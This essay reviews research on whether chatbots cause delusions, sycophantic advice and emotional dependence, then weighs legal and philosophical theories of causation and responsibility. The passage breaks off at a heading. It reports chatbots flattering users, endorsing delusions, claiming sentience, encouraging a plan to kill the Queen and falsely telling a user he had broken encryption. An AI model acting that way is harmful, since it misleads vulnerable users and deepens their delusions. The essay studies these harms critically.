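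This was a small study, and the two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours in each turn). The simulated user also didn't behave like a real one. At one point it claimed to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital while it carried on chatting, and GPT-5 went along with this. Kimi K2, which played the user, had the same instructions and opening messages each time, but after that it replied to whatever ChatGPT wrote. This let a bad early reply lead to worse ones later, as in a real feedback loop, but the four versions did not all answer the same messages.

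### Real conversations replayed to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on unchanged user messages. These came from 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, drawn from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote its own reply. After that reply was scored, the researchers discarded it and moved on to the next message in the original transcript. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored the replies using labels from the team's earlier study of chat logs. Automated scoring with these labels had agreed with human raters on just under 80 per cent of messages.

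The table shows how often several models displayed five of the 16 behaviours. For each behaviour, the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had displayed it, so these rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Facilitates violence | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 0.7% | 70.0% |
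| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 6.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 1.1% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 4.6% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 14.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 9.3% | 30.0% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 14.6% | 28.0% |

Every model family still showed some of the behaviours. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies to the romantic excerpts and failed to discourage self-harm in 30 per cent of the relevant ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed sentience and expressed romantic interest more often than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released others, so the figures may not describe the models people use today.

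Retesting GPT-4o gives a fairer baseline for judging a new model than the original chatbots' replies, which make progress look greater than it was. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but when the researchers retested it, the share of replies endorsing delusions was 36.7 per cent instead of 85.4. The researchers had selected the original chatbots' worst moments, and a new attempt at the same message will often be better by chance. The app's instructions and memory, which the test left out, may also have made the original replies worse.

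Models that were bigger or newer, or that reasoned before replying, were not always better. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed delusions in only 9 per cent of replies, but it also discouraged self-harm in only 5.7 per cent. A developer could therefore make a model agree with delusions less often without making it protective. When the larger Qwen model reasoned before replying, it often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

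Longer conversations made GPT-5.4's replies worse. It failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time, up from 30.0 per cent, when the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages. A longer history contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, but this didn't explain the whole effect. After allowing for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, Moore and colleagues found that each 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points. A safety test that uses only short conversations would miss this effect.

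OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. An OpenAI model judged the comparison, and OpenAI's newest models did well in it. There is no sign that this distorted the scores, but a judge from another company would make the ranking more convincing.

Given the same messages, Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot merely echoes its user. The results also show that by early 2026 a company could sell a chatbot that rarely endorsed delusions, but they don't show that this was possible when Brooks began his conversation in May 2025.

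Neither study shows that the better replies would have helped anyone, because no user read them. In the replay, each user's next message was still a response to the original chatbot. A person who had used GPT-5.4 from the start might never have written the later messages, or might have left for a more agreeable chatbot.

### Advice about real quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's behaviour affects people who discuss everyday disputes with it. In their main experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved. The researchers chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress,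 according to their 2025 preprint with the same title.

Afterwards the participants rated themselves on scales from 1 to 7. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points higher on being in the right, an increase of about 25 per cent. They rated themselves 0.49 points lower, or about 10 per cent, on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies had larger effects here, where they raised participants' sense of being right by 2.07 and 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 and 1.04 points. This may be because people have firmer views about their own quarrels than about invented ones. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. An apology or admission of fault appeared in 75 per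 cent of messages written after a disapproving reply and 50 per cent of those written after a sycophantic one.

Making the reply sound like a machine instead of a warm human being had no significant effect on these judgements, and neither did telling participants that an AI system had written it. They trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them as much as when they believed it came from a person. This is evidence against the proposal to protect young people by teaching them that a chatbot is only a tool.

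Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice, so someone who has had bad advice may seek more of it.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The researchers left one out because people in their tests tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results show that approval and disapproval lead to different judgements, but we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. The participants also reported their intentions straight after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

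Sycophancy had no such clear effect on opinions in Naveed and Fain's study of public policy discussions. People may be easier to influence about a private quarrel, where they have no published facts to check and strongly want to be in the right.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

A harmful pattern takes longer than eight turns to build up. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

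People who used the text chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent than people who used either voice chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, and 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice. On a scale from 1 to 4, loneliness was 0.03 points lower with the engaging voice and 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice. Personal topics made people 0.03 points lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but 0.06 points less dependent. All these differences were statistically significant but tiny.

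They may also be misleading, because the researchers calculated them as if everyone had chatted for the same amount of time, when people spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. If a design increases dependence by getting people to talk for longer, holding time constant hides that part of its effect.

Over the month, average loneliness fell slightly and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less social, even after allowing for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this result has the same weakness as the chat logs. Someone whose marriage was breaking down that month might have become lonelier and talked more to ChatGPT.

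Few participants came close to the kind of use that leads to a delusional spiral. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day. That adds up to about two and a half hours over the month, less than Brooks spent in a typical day.

In a newer trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the chatbot's personality more precisely. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it writes, to adjust how strongly Meta's Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a relationship with the user. Adding the vector made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers could therefore vary the dose, as in a drug trial, and users could not easily talk the model out of its role.

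Researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, which differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The researchers monitored participants' welfare throughout. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones over the four weeks, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

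| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Reliance on it between conversations | +2.71 |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Users' sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a combination psychologists also find in addiction. Everyday dependence on a chatbot could begin this way, though missing a chatbot a little after a month of daily use is far from addiction.

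Four weeks of conversations with the chatbot had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health. Users became most attached when the model was moderately relationship-seeking, rather than strongly so. Giving the model access to a user's earlier chats did not change how appealing people found it.

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's personality did. People told to discuss emotional matters scored 8.61 points higher for reliance than those told to discuss politics. This seems to conflict with the MIT and OpenAI trial, in which personal topics slightly reduced dependence. But that trial compared people assigned personal topics with people who could discuss anything, and the second group may have relied on ChatGPT for many different things. The two trials also measured dependence differently.

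Together, the trials show that a chatbot's design can change what people feel and intend, so it can help cause mild versions of some harmful patterns. They don't measure how much it contributes to delusions. A difference of a few points on an attachment scale might grow into something serious over hundreds of hours, or the effect might level off as the appeal did.

### Compared with what?

In each of these trials, the size of the effect depends on what the comparison group did. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the comparison can also determine whether the effect is harmful or beneficial. On this view, a chatbot has no single effect on its user, because an effect is always a difference from what would have happened otherwise. The but-for test is the philosophical version of this idea, but Tappin is concerned with how to interpret experiments.

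Tappin's main example is the study of personal conflicts. In one of its experiments, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people take their quarrels to an adviser like that. They are more likely to confide in a husband or a close friend, who may flatter them as much as any chatbot. The same study reported that AI models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but those humans were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Tappin accepts that the experiments were well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI, but he objects to the conclusion that using sycophantic AI is worse than what people would otherwise do.

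Research on loneliness supports Tappin's point. In an experiment he describes, people spent 15 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and the other two activities did not reduce it, so whether the chatbot seems helpful depends on what it is compared with. The study did not test an evening with friends, and the chatbot might have looked harmful by that comparison. Tappin warns that the researchers dropped some participants because of answers they gave after the conversations, which can bias the results.

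A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts trained for mental health treatment, has the same problem. Therabot improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders over four weeks, but the comparison group was on a waiting list. Some research suggests that waiting for treatment makes people feel worse, which would make any treatment look better. But some patients would otherwise have had to wait months for treatment, and for them the waiting list was the right comparison.

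### A worked example

Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her sister and was mostly in the wrong, so the best outcome is an apology. If she discusses the quarrel with a flattering chatbot, the chance that she will apologise is 40 per cent. The table compares this with four other things she might do. All the numbers are invented.

| Alternative | Chance of an apology | Effect of the flattering chatbot by comparison |
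|---|---|---|
| She broods alone | 30% | 10 points better |
| She talks to a loyal friend | 40% | No difference |
| She asks strangers online | 55% | 15 points worse |
| She uses a more candid version of the chatbot | 60% | 20 points worse |

The chatbot and its replies are the same in every row, yet it is helpful by one comparison and harmful by another.

Which row matters depends on the decision. When deciding how to design the chatbot, the company should compare the flattering version with the candid one, since it could sell either. By that standard the flattering design is harmful, and the company can't defend it by pointing out that brooding alone would have been worse.

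For a government considering a ban, the right baseline is what users would do without the chatbot. Suppose half of them would brood alone, 30 per cent would talk to a friend and 20 per cent would ask strangers. The average chance of an apology would then be 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 55, which is 38 per cent. A ban would slightly reduce the number of apologies, while a redesign would greatly increase it. It is therefore consistent to believe that a chatbot's design harms people and that banning it would leave them worse off.

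Making the chatbot more candid would help less if users disliked candour and left. If a quarter of them moved to a competitor's flattering chatbot, the average would be 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40, or 55 per cent, which is still much better than 40. If nearly everyone left, the redesign would achieve almost nothing unless the competitor changed too.

An average can also hide rare but severe harms. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly less lonely and drives ten to suicide, a trial with a thousand participants would probably detect only the benefit. Tappin's argument applies to each outcome separately and provides no way to weigh one against another.

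It also gives a clearer standard for judging the research on design. GPT-4o and GPT-5 make a good comparison for a design question because OpenAI sold both. The disapproving chatbot is less suitable, since a company that wanted to reduce flattery would not build a chatbot that condemns its users. A better comparison would be a chatbot that helps the user consider the other person's side, which the sycophantic replies rarely did.

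The biggest gap in the evidence on banning chatbots is that nobody knows well what they replace. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, including experiments in which some users give up the product for a while. Such an experiment would be easier to justify than one that exposes people to a harmful chatbot, but it would still need safeguards, since people who have become attached to a chatbot may be distressed to lose it.

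## Can the harm be divided into the user's share and the system's share?

Trials compare groups of people, but a family or a court wants to know whether the chatbot caused one person's harm and, often, how much of it. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which something caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test for factual causes in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. It appeals to people because, when they judge an act, they care whether it made a difference.

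### Two causes that would each be enough

Suppose two fires merge and destroy a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause, because the other would have burned the house down anyway. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reject this result as contrary to common sense and court decisions.

A chatbot could raise the same problem. In an invented case, Martin vaguely suspects that his neighbour is bugging his flat. He describes his suspicion to a chatbot and to an online forum, and reads both sets of replies together. They all agree with him, and he becomes convinced. Given his suspicion, either the chatbot or the forum would have been enough to convince him, but with neither he would have stayed unsure. Under the but-for test, neither the chatbot nor the forum caused his delusion. His own suspicion passes the test, so he appears to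 have deluded himself without help.

Some lawyers and philosophers defend the test by describing the harm in more detail. If the harm is "the destruction of the house by two fires", then each fire was necessary for it. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, and that the same method could make the victim's hat a cause of the injury. This mistake is easy to make with delusions. Allan Brooks would probably never have believed in "chronoarithmics" without ChatGPT, since the name came from its replies. But the harm was three weeks of delusion followed by suicidal thoughts, and it is much less certain that he would have avoided anything of that kind without ChatGPT.

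### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", as an alternative to the but-for test. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of the set would not have been enough. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Wright calls this weak necessity. The but-for test requires strong necessity, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the condition, even with everything else that was present.

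Martin's suspicion and the chatbot's agreement were together enough to convince him. His suspicion alone was not, so the chatbot's agreement was a cause. The forum was a cause for the same reason, since his suspicion and the forum were also enough together. His suspicion was a cause because it was part of both combinations.

This result is sensible, but it does not assign anyone a share of the harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) describes a railway bridge that collapses when it carries 16 units of weight or more. A train weighs 10, and three people have wrongly left weights of 6, 3 and 3 units on the bridge. All three pass the NESS test, although the person who left 6 units seems to have contributed more than either of the others.

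The test also depends on knowing which conditions are sufficient for an outcome. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Halpern (2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, which she was not. Halpern replies that the test doesn't define "sufficient" in a way that requires this extra condition.

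For chatbots, the gap is more practical. Wright and Puppe base sufficiency on causal laws. We know roughly what it takes to burn down a house, but nobody knows a set of conditions that always produces a delusion. The sufficient sets are given in Martin's case, but in a real case an expert would have to guess at them.

### Halpern and Pearl's account

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, make the assumptions explicit by writing them as equations. Let S stand for Martin's suspicion, C for the chatbot's agreement, F for the forum's agreement and B for his fixed belief. Each is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. The story then becomes:

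B = min(S, max(C, F))

So B is 1 only if S is 1 and at least one of C and F is 1. Put simply, a factor is a cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition if it meets three conditions.

1. The factor and the harm both occurred.
2. In some permitted variation of the other circumstances, the harm occurs with the factor and does not occur without it.
3. The factor contains no unnecessary parts.

To test the chatbot, we set F to 0, as if the forum had never replied. B is then 1 if the chatbot agrees and 0 if it does not, so the chatbot's agreement was a cause. The same test shows that the forum's reply was also a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, identified conditions under which this definition agrees with a formal version of the NESS test, and these conditions hold in all the examples that he and Pearl had considered.

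The second condition also handles cases in which one cause takes effect before another. Suppose the chatbot convinces Martin on Monday and he reads the forum only on Tuesday. The forum would have convinced him if the chatbot had not, but it came too late. The model therefore needs another variable for whether the forum's replies reached him while he still had doubts. They did not, and we must hold that fact fixed when we test whether the forum was a cause. The forum then fails the condition. Halpern compares such a variable to the side from which a bullet entered a body, which can show who fired the fatal shot. With a chatbot, message dates and browser history could provide similar evidence.

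Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives a stricter version, which allows the other factors to be held only at their actual values. If Martin reads both sets of replies together, removing only the chatbot changes nothing. Only removing both the chatbot and the forum prevents the belief, so they form a single cause with two parts. This definition may fit the idea of a joint contribution better, but it still gives no way to divide the cause between its parts.

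In every version, the verdict depends on the causal model, and people can disagree about what belongs in it. Halpern considers a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick patient. The patient seems to remain ill because his assigned doctor didn't treat him, not because the other 99 didn't. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of how normal different situations are, so that a factor counts as a cause only if the alternative without it is at least as normal as what happened. On this approach, a chatbot's failure to question a delusion is a cause if chatbots normally question delusions, or ought to. Otherwise it is part of the background.

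Wright and Puppe would object to this, because they want to settle what caused a harm before asking who is responsible for it. A ranking based on what chatbots ought to do mixes the two questions. Halpern admits that a modeller could use the ranking to exclude any cause they didn't want to find. Enno Fischer adds that such definitions can help the law only if someone can supply suitable models of real cases (*Broken brakes and dreaming drivers*, 2024, listed on PhilArchive).

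### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the definition to allow for degrees. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. If a candidate wins an election 11 to 0, five supporters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1.

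In Martin's case, the belief would depend on the chatbot if the forum were removed. Because that is one change, the chatbot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and so is the forum's. His suspicion has a degree of 1 because the belief depended on it without any changes.

These numbers measure how close each factor came to being decisive. They add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of the harm. But if Martin had consulted three equally agreeable chatbots as well as the forum, each chatbot's degree would have been 1/4, even though its behavior was the same. A company should not be able to reduce its responsibility by pointing out that its competitors' products flattered the same user.

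Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions variants, such as one in which the degree halves with each change required. He also cites some evidence that people assign responsibility roughly this way. But Chockler and Halpern say their definition leaves out intentions and alternative courses of action, both of which moral judgement requires.

They account for knowledge separately, in their definition of blame. A party's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it knew or should have known before it acted. Suppose that, before releasing the chatbot, the developer thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a case like Martin's, in which its degree of responsibility would be 1/2, and otherwise expected no harm. Its degree of blame would be 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. If it had ignored tests showing that the chance was 60 per cent, its degree of blame based on what it should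 have known would be 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3.

### Why the percentages do not add up to 100

The causes discussed so far either produce the harm or don't, but a chatbot is more likely to change the probability of harm. The invented figures below give the chance that a user develops a serious delusion.

| User | Candid chatbot | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not vulnerable | 1% | 2% |
| Vulnerable | 5% | 20% |

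For a vulnerable user of the sycophantic chatbot, removing the sycophancy would cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent, a reduction of 75 per cent. Removing the vulnerability instead would cut it from 20 to 2 per cent, a reduction of 90 per cent. The two reductions add up to 165 per cent.

Both figures are correct. They overlap because many of the delusions need both factors, so removing either one prevents them. As *Educational note* explains, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed in 1976 that diseases arise from combinations of causes that are sufficient only together. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease attributable to several exposures can therefore add up to more than 100 per cent. A developer that claims its redesign would prevent 75 per cent of the risk is not admitting to 75 per cent of the responsibility, and it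 can't use the 90 per cent figure to argue that its own share is only 10 per cent.

We can still make the shares add up to the total by using the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing joint gains and costs. We add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one contributes. Here the two factors together raise the risk from 1 to 20 per cent, so there are 19 percentage points to divide.

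| Order | Added by vulnerability | Added by sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability first | 4 points | 15 points |
| Sycophancy first | 18 points | 1 point |
| Average | 11 points | 8 points |

The method has the advantage that it can distinguish larger contributions from smaller ones. In the bridge example, it assigns two-thirds of the damage to the 6-unit weight and one-sixth to each of the smaller ones, whereas Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each of the three a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

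But the average depends on an assumption about fairness. Vulnerability alone adds 4 points and sycophancy alone adds 1, while the other 14 points arise only when the two occur together. The Shapley value splits these 14 points equally because it gives both orders equal weight, but no fact about the users or the chatbot requires an equal split. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, a study from another field, presents its Shapley values as an allocation under a chosen model and "not as a causal claim".

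Other divisions fit the figures equally well. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, assign effects according to a fixed order of causes. If we put vulnerability first because it usually exists before the conversations begin, sycophancy gets 15 points instead of 8. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez use the weighted Shapley value to represent a two-step legal process that apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. A court could use the weights to assign more of the 14 points to a company that had ignored warnings. The result might be fair, but it would rest partly on a judgement of fault.

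The split also changes if we count the factors differently. Suppose the vulnerability consists of insomnia and isolation, and neither has any effect without the other. If we count them separately, there are three factors instead of two, and the Shapley value for sycophancy falls from 8 points to about 5.7, although every user's risk is unchanged. A company would therefore have an incentive to list as many of the user's troubles as possible.

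### Turning a loop into a chain

In a feedback loop, the user's belief and the chatbot's replies seem to cause each other, but Halpern's definition covers only models in which no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. He notes that choosing different variables can often remove such circles. For a conversation, we can replace "the user's belief" with separate variables for the belief before the first reply, after it, and after the second reply. Each belief or reply then depends only on earlier ones.

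Suppose Martin now talks only to the chatbot, and we could measure the strength of his suspicion. It starts at 1, each agreeing reply multiplies it by 1.5, and he stops leaving his flat once it reaches 5. After four agreeing replies it is about 5.1. If he had never had the suspicion, there would have been nothing to multiply. But if the third and fourth replies had questioned the suspicion and each had halved it, it would have ended at about 0.6.

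Martin started the loop and the chatbot kept it going, and his staying indoors depended on both. We can't infer who kept the loop going from who started it. If the chatbot had been the first to mention bugging, in reply to a question about noises in the wall, the later steps would have been the same. In a real conversation, the user may start some parts of a delusion and the chatbot others, as happened with Brooks.

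When the loop is unrolled into a chain of events, each event can cause the next without the first being a cause of the last. Halpern describes a patient who needs one dose of a drug and would die from two. Monday's doctor gives him a dose, so Tuesday's doctor does not. Not getting a second dose is a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. Monday's dose is not, because without it he would have received the drug on Tuesday and lived anyway. Likewise, a user's first question may lead to a reply that leads to a delusion, but the question is not a cause of the delusion if he would have reached it by another route. We therefore have to check whether each event was a cause of the final harm as well as of the next event.

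The degree of responsibility depends on how finely we divide the conversation. Suppose a chatbot sends five agreeing replies and any three would have convinced the user. We would have to remove two replies before any other became decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If we treat the five replies as one factor, its degree is 1. The second description seems more appropriate for a company that controls how all the replies are produced. The strength of each link is a separate matter, and estimates from chat logs, such as Mehta and colleagues', measure prediction and don't prove causation.

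### A user who was already vulnerable

Companies and sceptics often point out that a harmed user was already ill, lonely or prone to strange beliefs. If the illness would have led to the same harm at about the same time whatever the chatbot replied, the chatbot made no difference. If the illness only made the user easier to convince, the chatbot still contributed to the harm. In the invented figures, that contribution is larger for vulnerable users, because sycophancy adds 15 points to their risk and 1 point to anyone else's.

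Under the common law, a wrongdoer takes the victim as found. If someone hits a man with an abnormally thin skull and the man dies from a blow that would only have bruised another person, the attacker is liable for the death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule applies even if the harm depends on a freakishly abnormal condition, as long as the condition existed before the defendant acted.

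The rule also suggests a different baseline for dividing the risk. Ferey and Dehez divide damage only among wrongdoers and measure it from a baseline in which nobody acts wrongfully. A user's illness is not a wrongful act, so it belongs to the baseline. For a vulnerable user, the baseline risk is 5 per cent, and the remaining 15 percentage points all come from the sycophancy. On this view, it was a mistake to count vulnerability as the user's "share", because vulnerability is not something the user did.

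But the rule applies only to someone who has done wrong and caused harm, so we cannot use it to prove either. A developer might argue that an agreeable reply isn't like a blow to the head. The law also has what Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation, under which a defendant may escape responsibility if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway for reasons that were nobody's fault. For Alex Taylor, who was already seriously ill, the dispute would be over how likely a similar crisis was without the chatbot, which his diagnoses alone do not settle.

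### Coincidence among very many users

The hardest objection is that ChatGPT has so many users that many would develop psychosis even if it had no effect on anyone. Suppose one person in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, which is again an invented figure. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would then have 160,000 such episodes a year without ChatGPT causing any of them. Many of these people would talk to ChatGPT while they became ill, and their transcripts would be full of delusions. Journalists could therefore report many such cases even if the chatbot had caused none of them.

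This is a good reason to distrust lists of cases, but a real effect could also go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 16,000 more episodes a year, which might be hard to notice among the 160,000. Rarity also doesn't show that a harm is accidental. The law does excuse some harms as coincidences even when they would not have happened without the defendant's act. If a chatbot warns a user about spies and lightning strikes him while he is outside looking for them, the warning led to his injury only by coincidence. A meeting between a sycophantic chatbot and a vulnerable person is different because, although it may be unlikely for any one user, it is certain to happen many times among hundreds of millions of users.

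Group data could help separate coincidence from causation. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 vulnerable users of a sycophantic chatbot and 1,000 similar users of a candid one, and found the invented rates from the table. In the first group 200 people would develop delusions, compared with 50 in the second. If the groups were alike, only about 50 people in the first group would have developed delusions without the sycophancy, so at least 150 of the 200 would have avoided them. For someone picked at random from the 200, the chance that the sycophancy made the difference would be at least 75 per cent, but this would not mean that it caused 75 per cent of each person's delusion.

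The data would not show which people were among the 150. They also would not rule out harm to the other 50, since the chatbot might have made their delusions start sooner or become worse. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* credits the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins with distinguishing excess cases, the additional ones that appear when a risk factor is present, from etiologic cases, which the factor helped cause. Comparing rates measures only the number of excess cases.

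Nobody appears to have measured these four risks among real chatbot users. Wright and Puppe argue that even with good figures, courts should require a belief about what happened in the particular case, not just a statistical probability, and that they usually do. The evidence for that belief has to come from the person's own history. The case against the chatbot would be stronger if a transcript showed the user's belief first appearing in the chatbot's reply, and weaker if a diary recorded the same belief, just as firmly held, months earlier.

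## Does the user's own choice end the system's contribution?

Even when a transcript shows that a harmful idea began in a chatbot's reply, the company can answer that the user decided what to do about it. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user, wrote to the National Security Agency himself. Many people think such a decision makes the result the user's own.

### The argument from free choice

The classic version of this argument comes from *Causation in the Law*, which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying, a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. There would have been no forest fire without the cigarette, but most people would say the second man caused it.

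Summers (2018), in *Commonsense causation in the law*, quotes the rule that Hart and Honoré drew from such cases. An earlier event stops counting as the cause when "the free deliberate and informed act or omission of a human being" exploits the situation that event created, even if the later act was likely. Summers finds support for the rule in psychological experiments on how people pick out causes. He also quotes the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who calls judges' appeals to common sense "an empty slogan" and thinks legal policy really decides these cases.

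The cigarette is still one of the conditions without which the forest would not have burned, so the lawyers' phrase that the later act "breaks the chain of causation" is misleading. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in his version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation in the law, notes that the law accepts that the first act remains a cause and limits only what the first person must answer for. A user's free choice therefore can't undo a chatbot's causal contribution. At most it relieves the people behind the chatbot of responsibility for what the user did.

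The rule also doesn't cover every harmful pattern. Hart and Honoré gave special weight to acts whose results were intended. A suicide or an attack can be an act of this kind, but nobody decides to become deluded. Brooks chose to keep talking to ChatGPT, much as a smoker chooses to keep smoking. He may have been careless, but he didn't intend the harm that followed.

### Advice, inducement and opportunity

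Hart and Honoré accepted that one person can be responsible for what another freely does. In a later entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Honoré listed ways of influencing others that the law may treat as grounds for responsibility, including advising, encouraging, deceiving, misinforming and providing opportunities. The table sorts these by their effect on the other person's choice.

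| Influence | Effect on the choice | Does the influencer count as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an opportunity | Makes the act possible or easier | Sometimes, as when the influencer neglected an ordinary precaution |
| Advising or encouraging | Adds a reason that the person can weigh | Not usually, though the influencer may still be responsible |
| Coercing or deceiving | Changes the options, or what the person believes about them | Yes |

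Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who leaves a car unlocked in an area where thefts are common. The thief acts freely, but the owner made the theft easier. Gardner suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they give only an opportunity.

The but-for test is hard to apply to advice because people usually have several reasons for what they do. Honoré points out that we often can't tell whether someone would have decided differently without one of those reasons, only that the reasons together were enough.

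A chatbot can exert more than one of these influences in a single conversation. It gives a user an opportunity when it supplies a fact they could have looked up. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion encouraged him by calling his plan to kill the Queen wise. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks were closer to deception. It told him that he had broken modern encryption and should warn the authorities, so although he wrote his letters deliberately, he did not make an informed decision.

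Whether a choice is informed depends on what the person choosing knows. A walker who crosses a dangerous bridge because a sign marks it as safe has not made an informed choice, whether someone put up the sign out of malice or by mistake. Similarly, a chatbot's false reply can leave a user's choice uninformed even if the reply isn't a lie, which requires an intention to mislead. A chatbot may have no settled intention, since its replies can encourage a plan one day and oppose it the next.

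The chatbot's lack of intention matters more when it encourages the user. A friend who urges someone on wants something, and the person may be afraid to disappoint the friend. There is no good evidence that a chatbot wants anything in this way, but a user who believes it does may feel the same pressure. The effect on the user's choice therefore depends partly on what the user believes about the chatbot.

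### Commonwealth v. Carter

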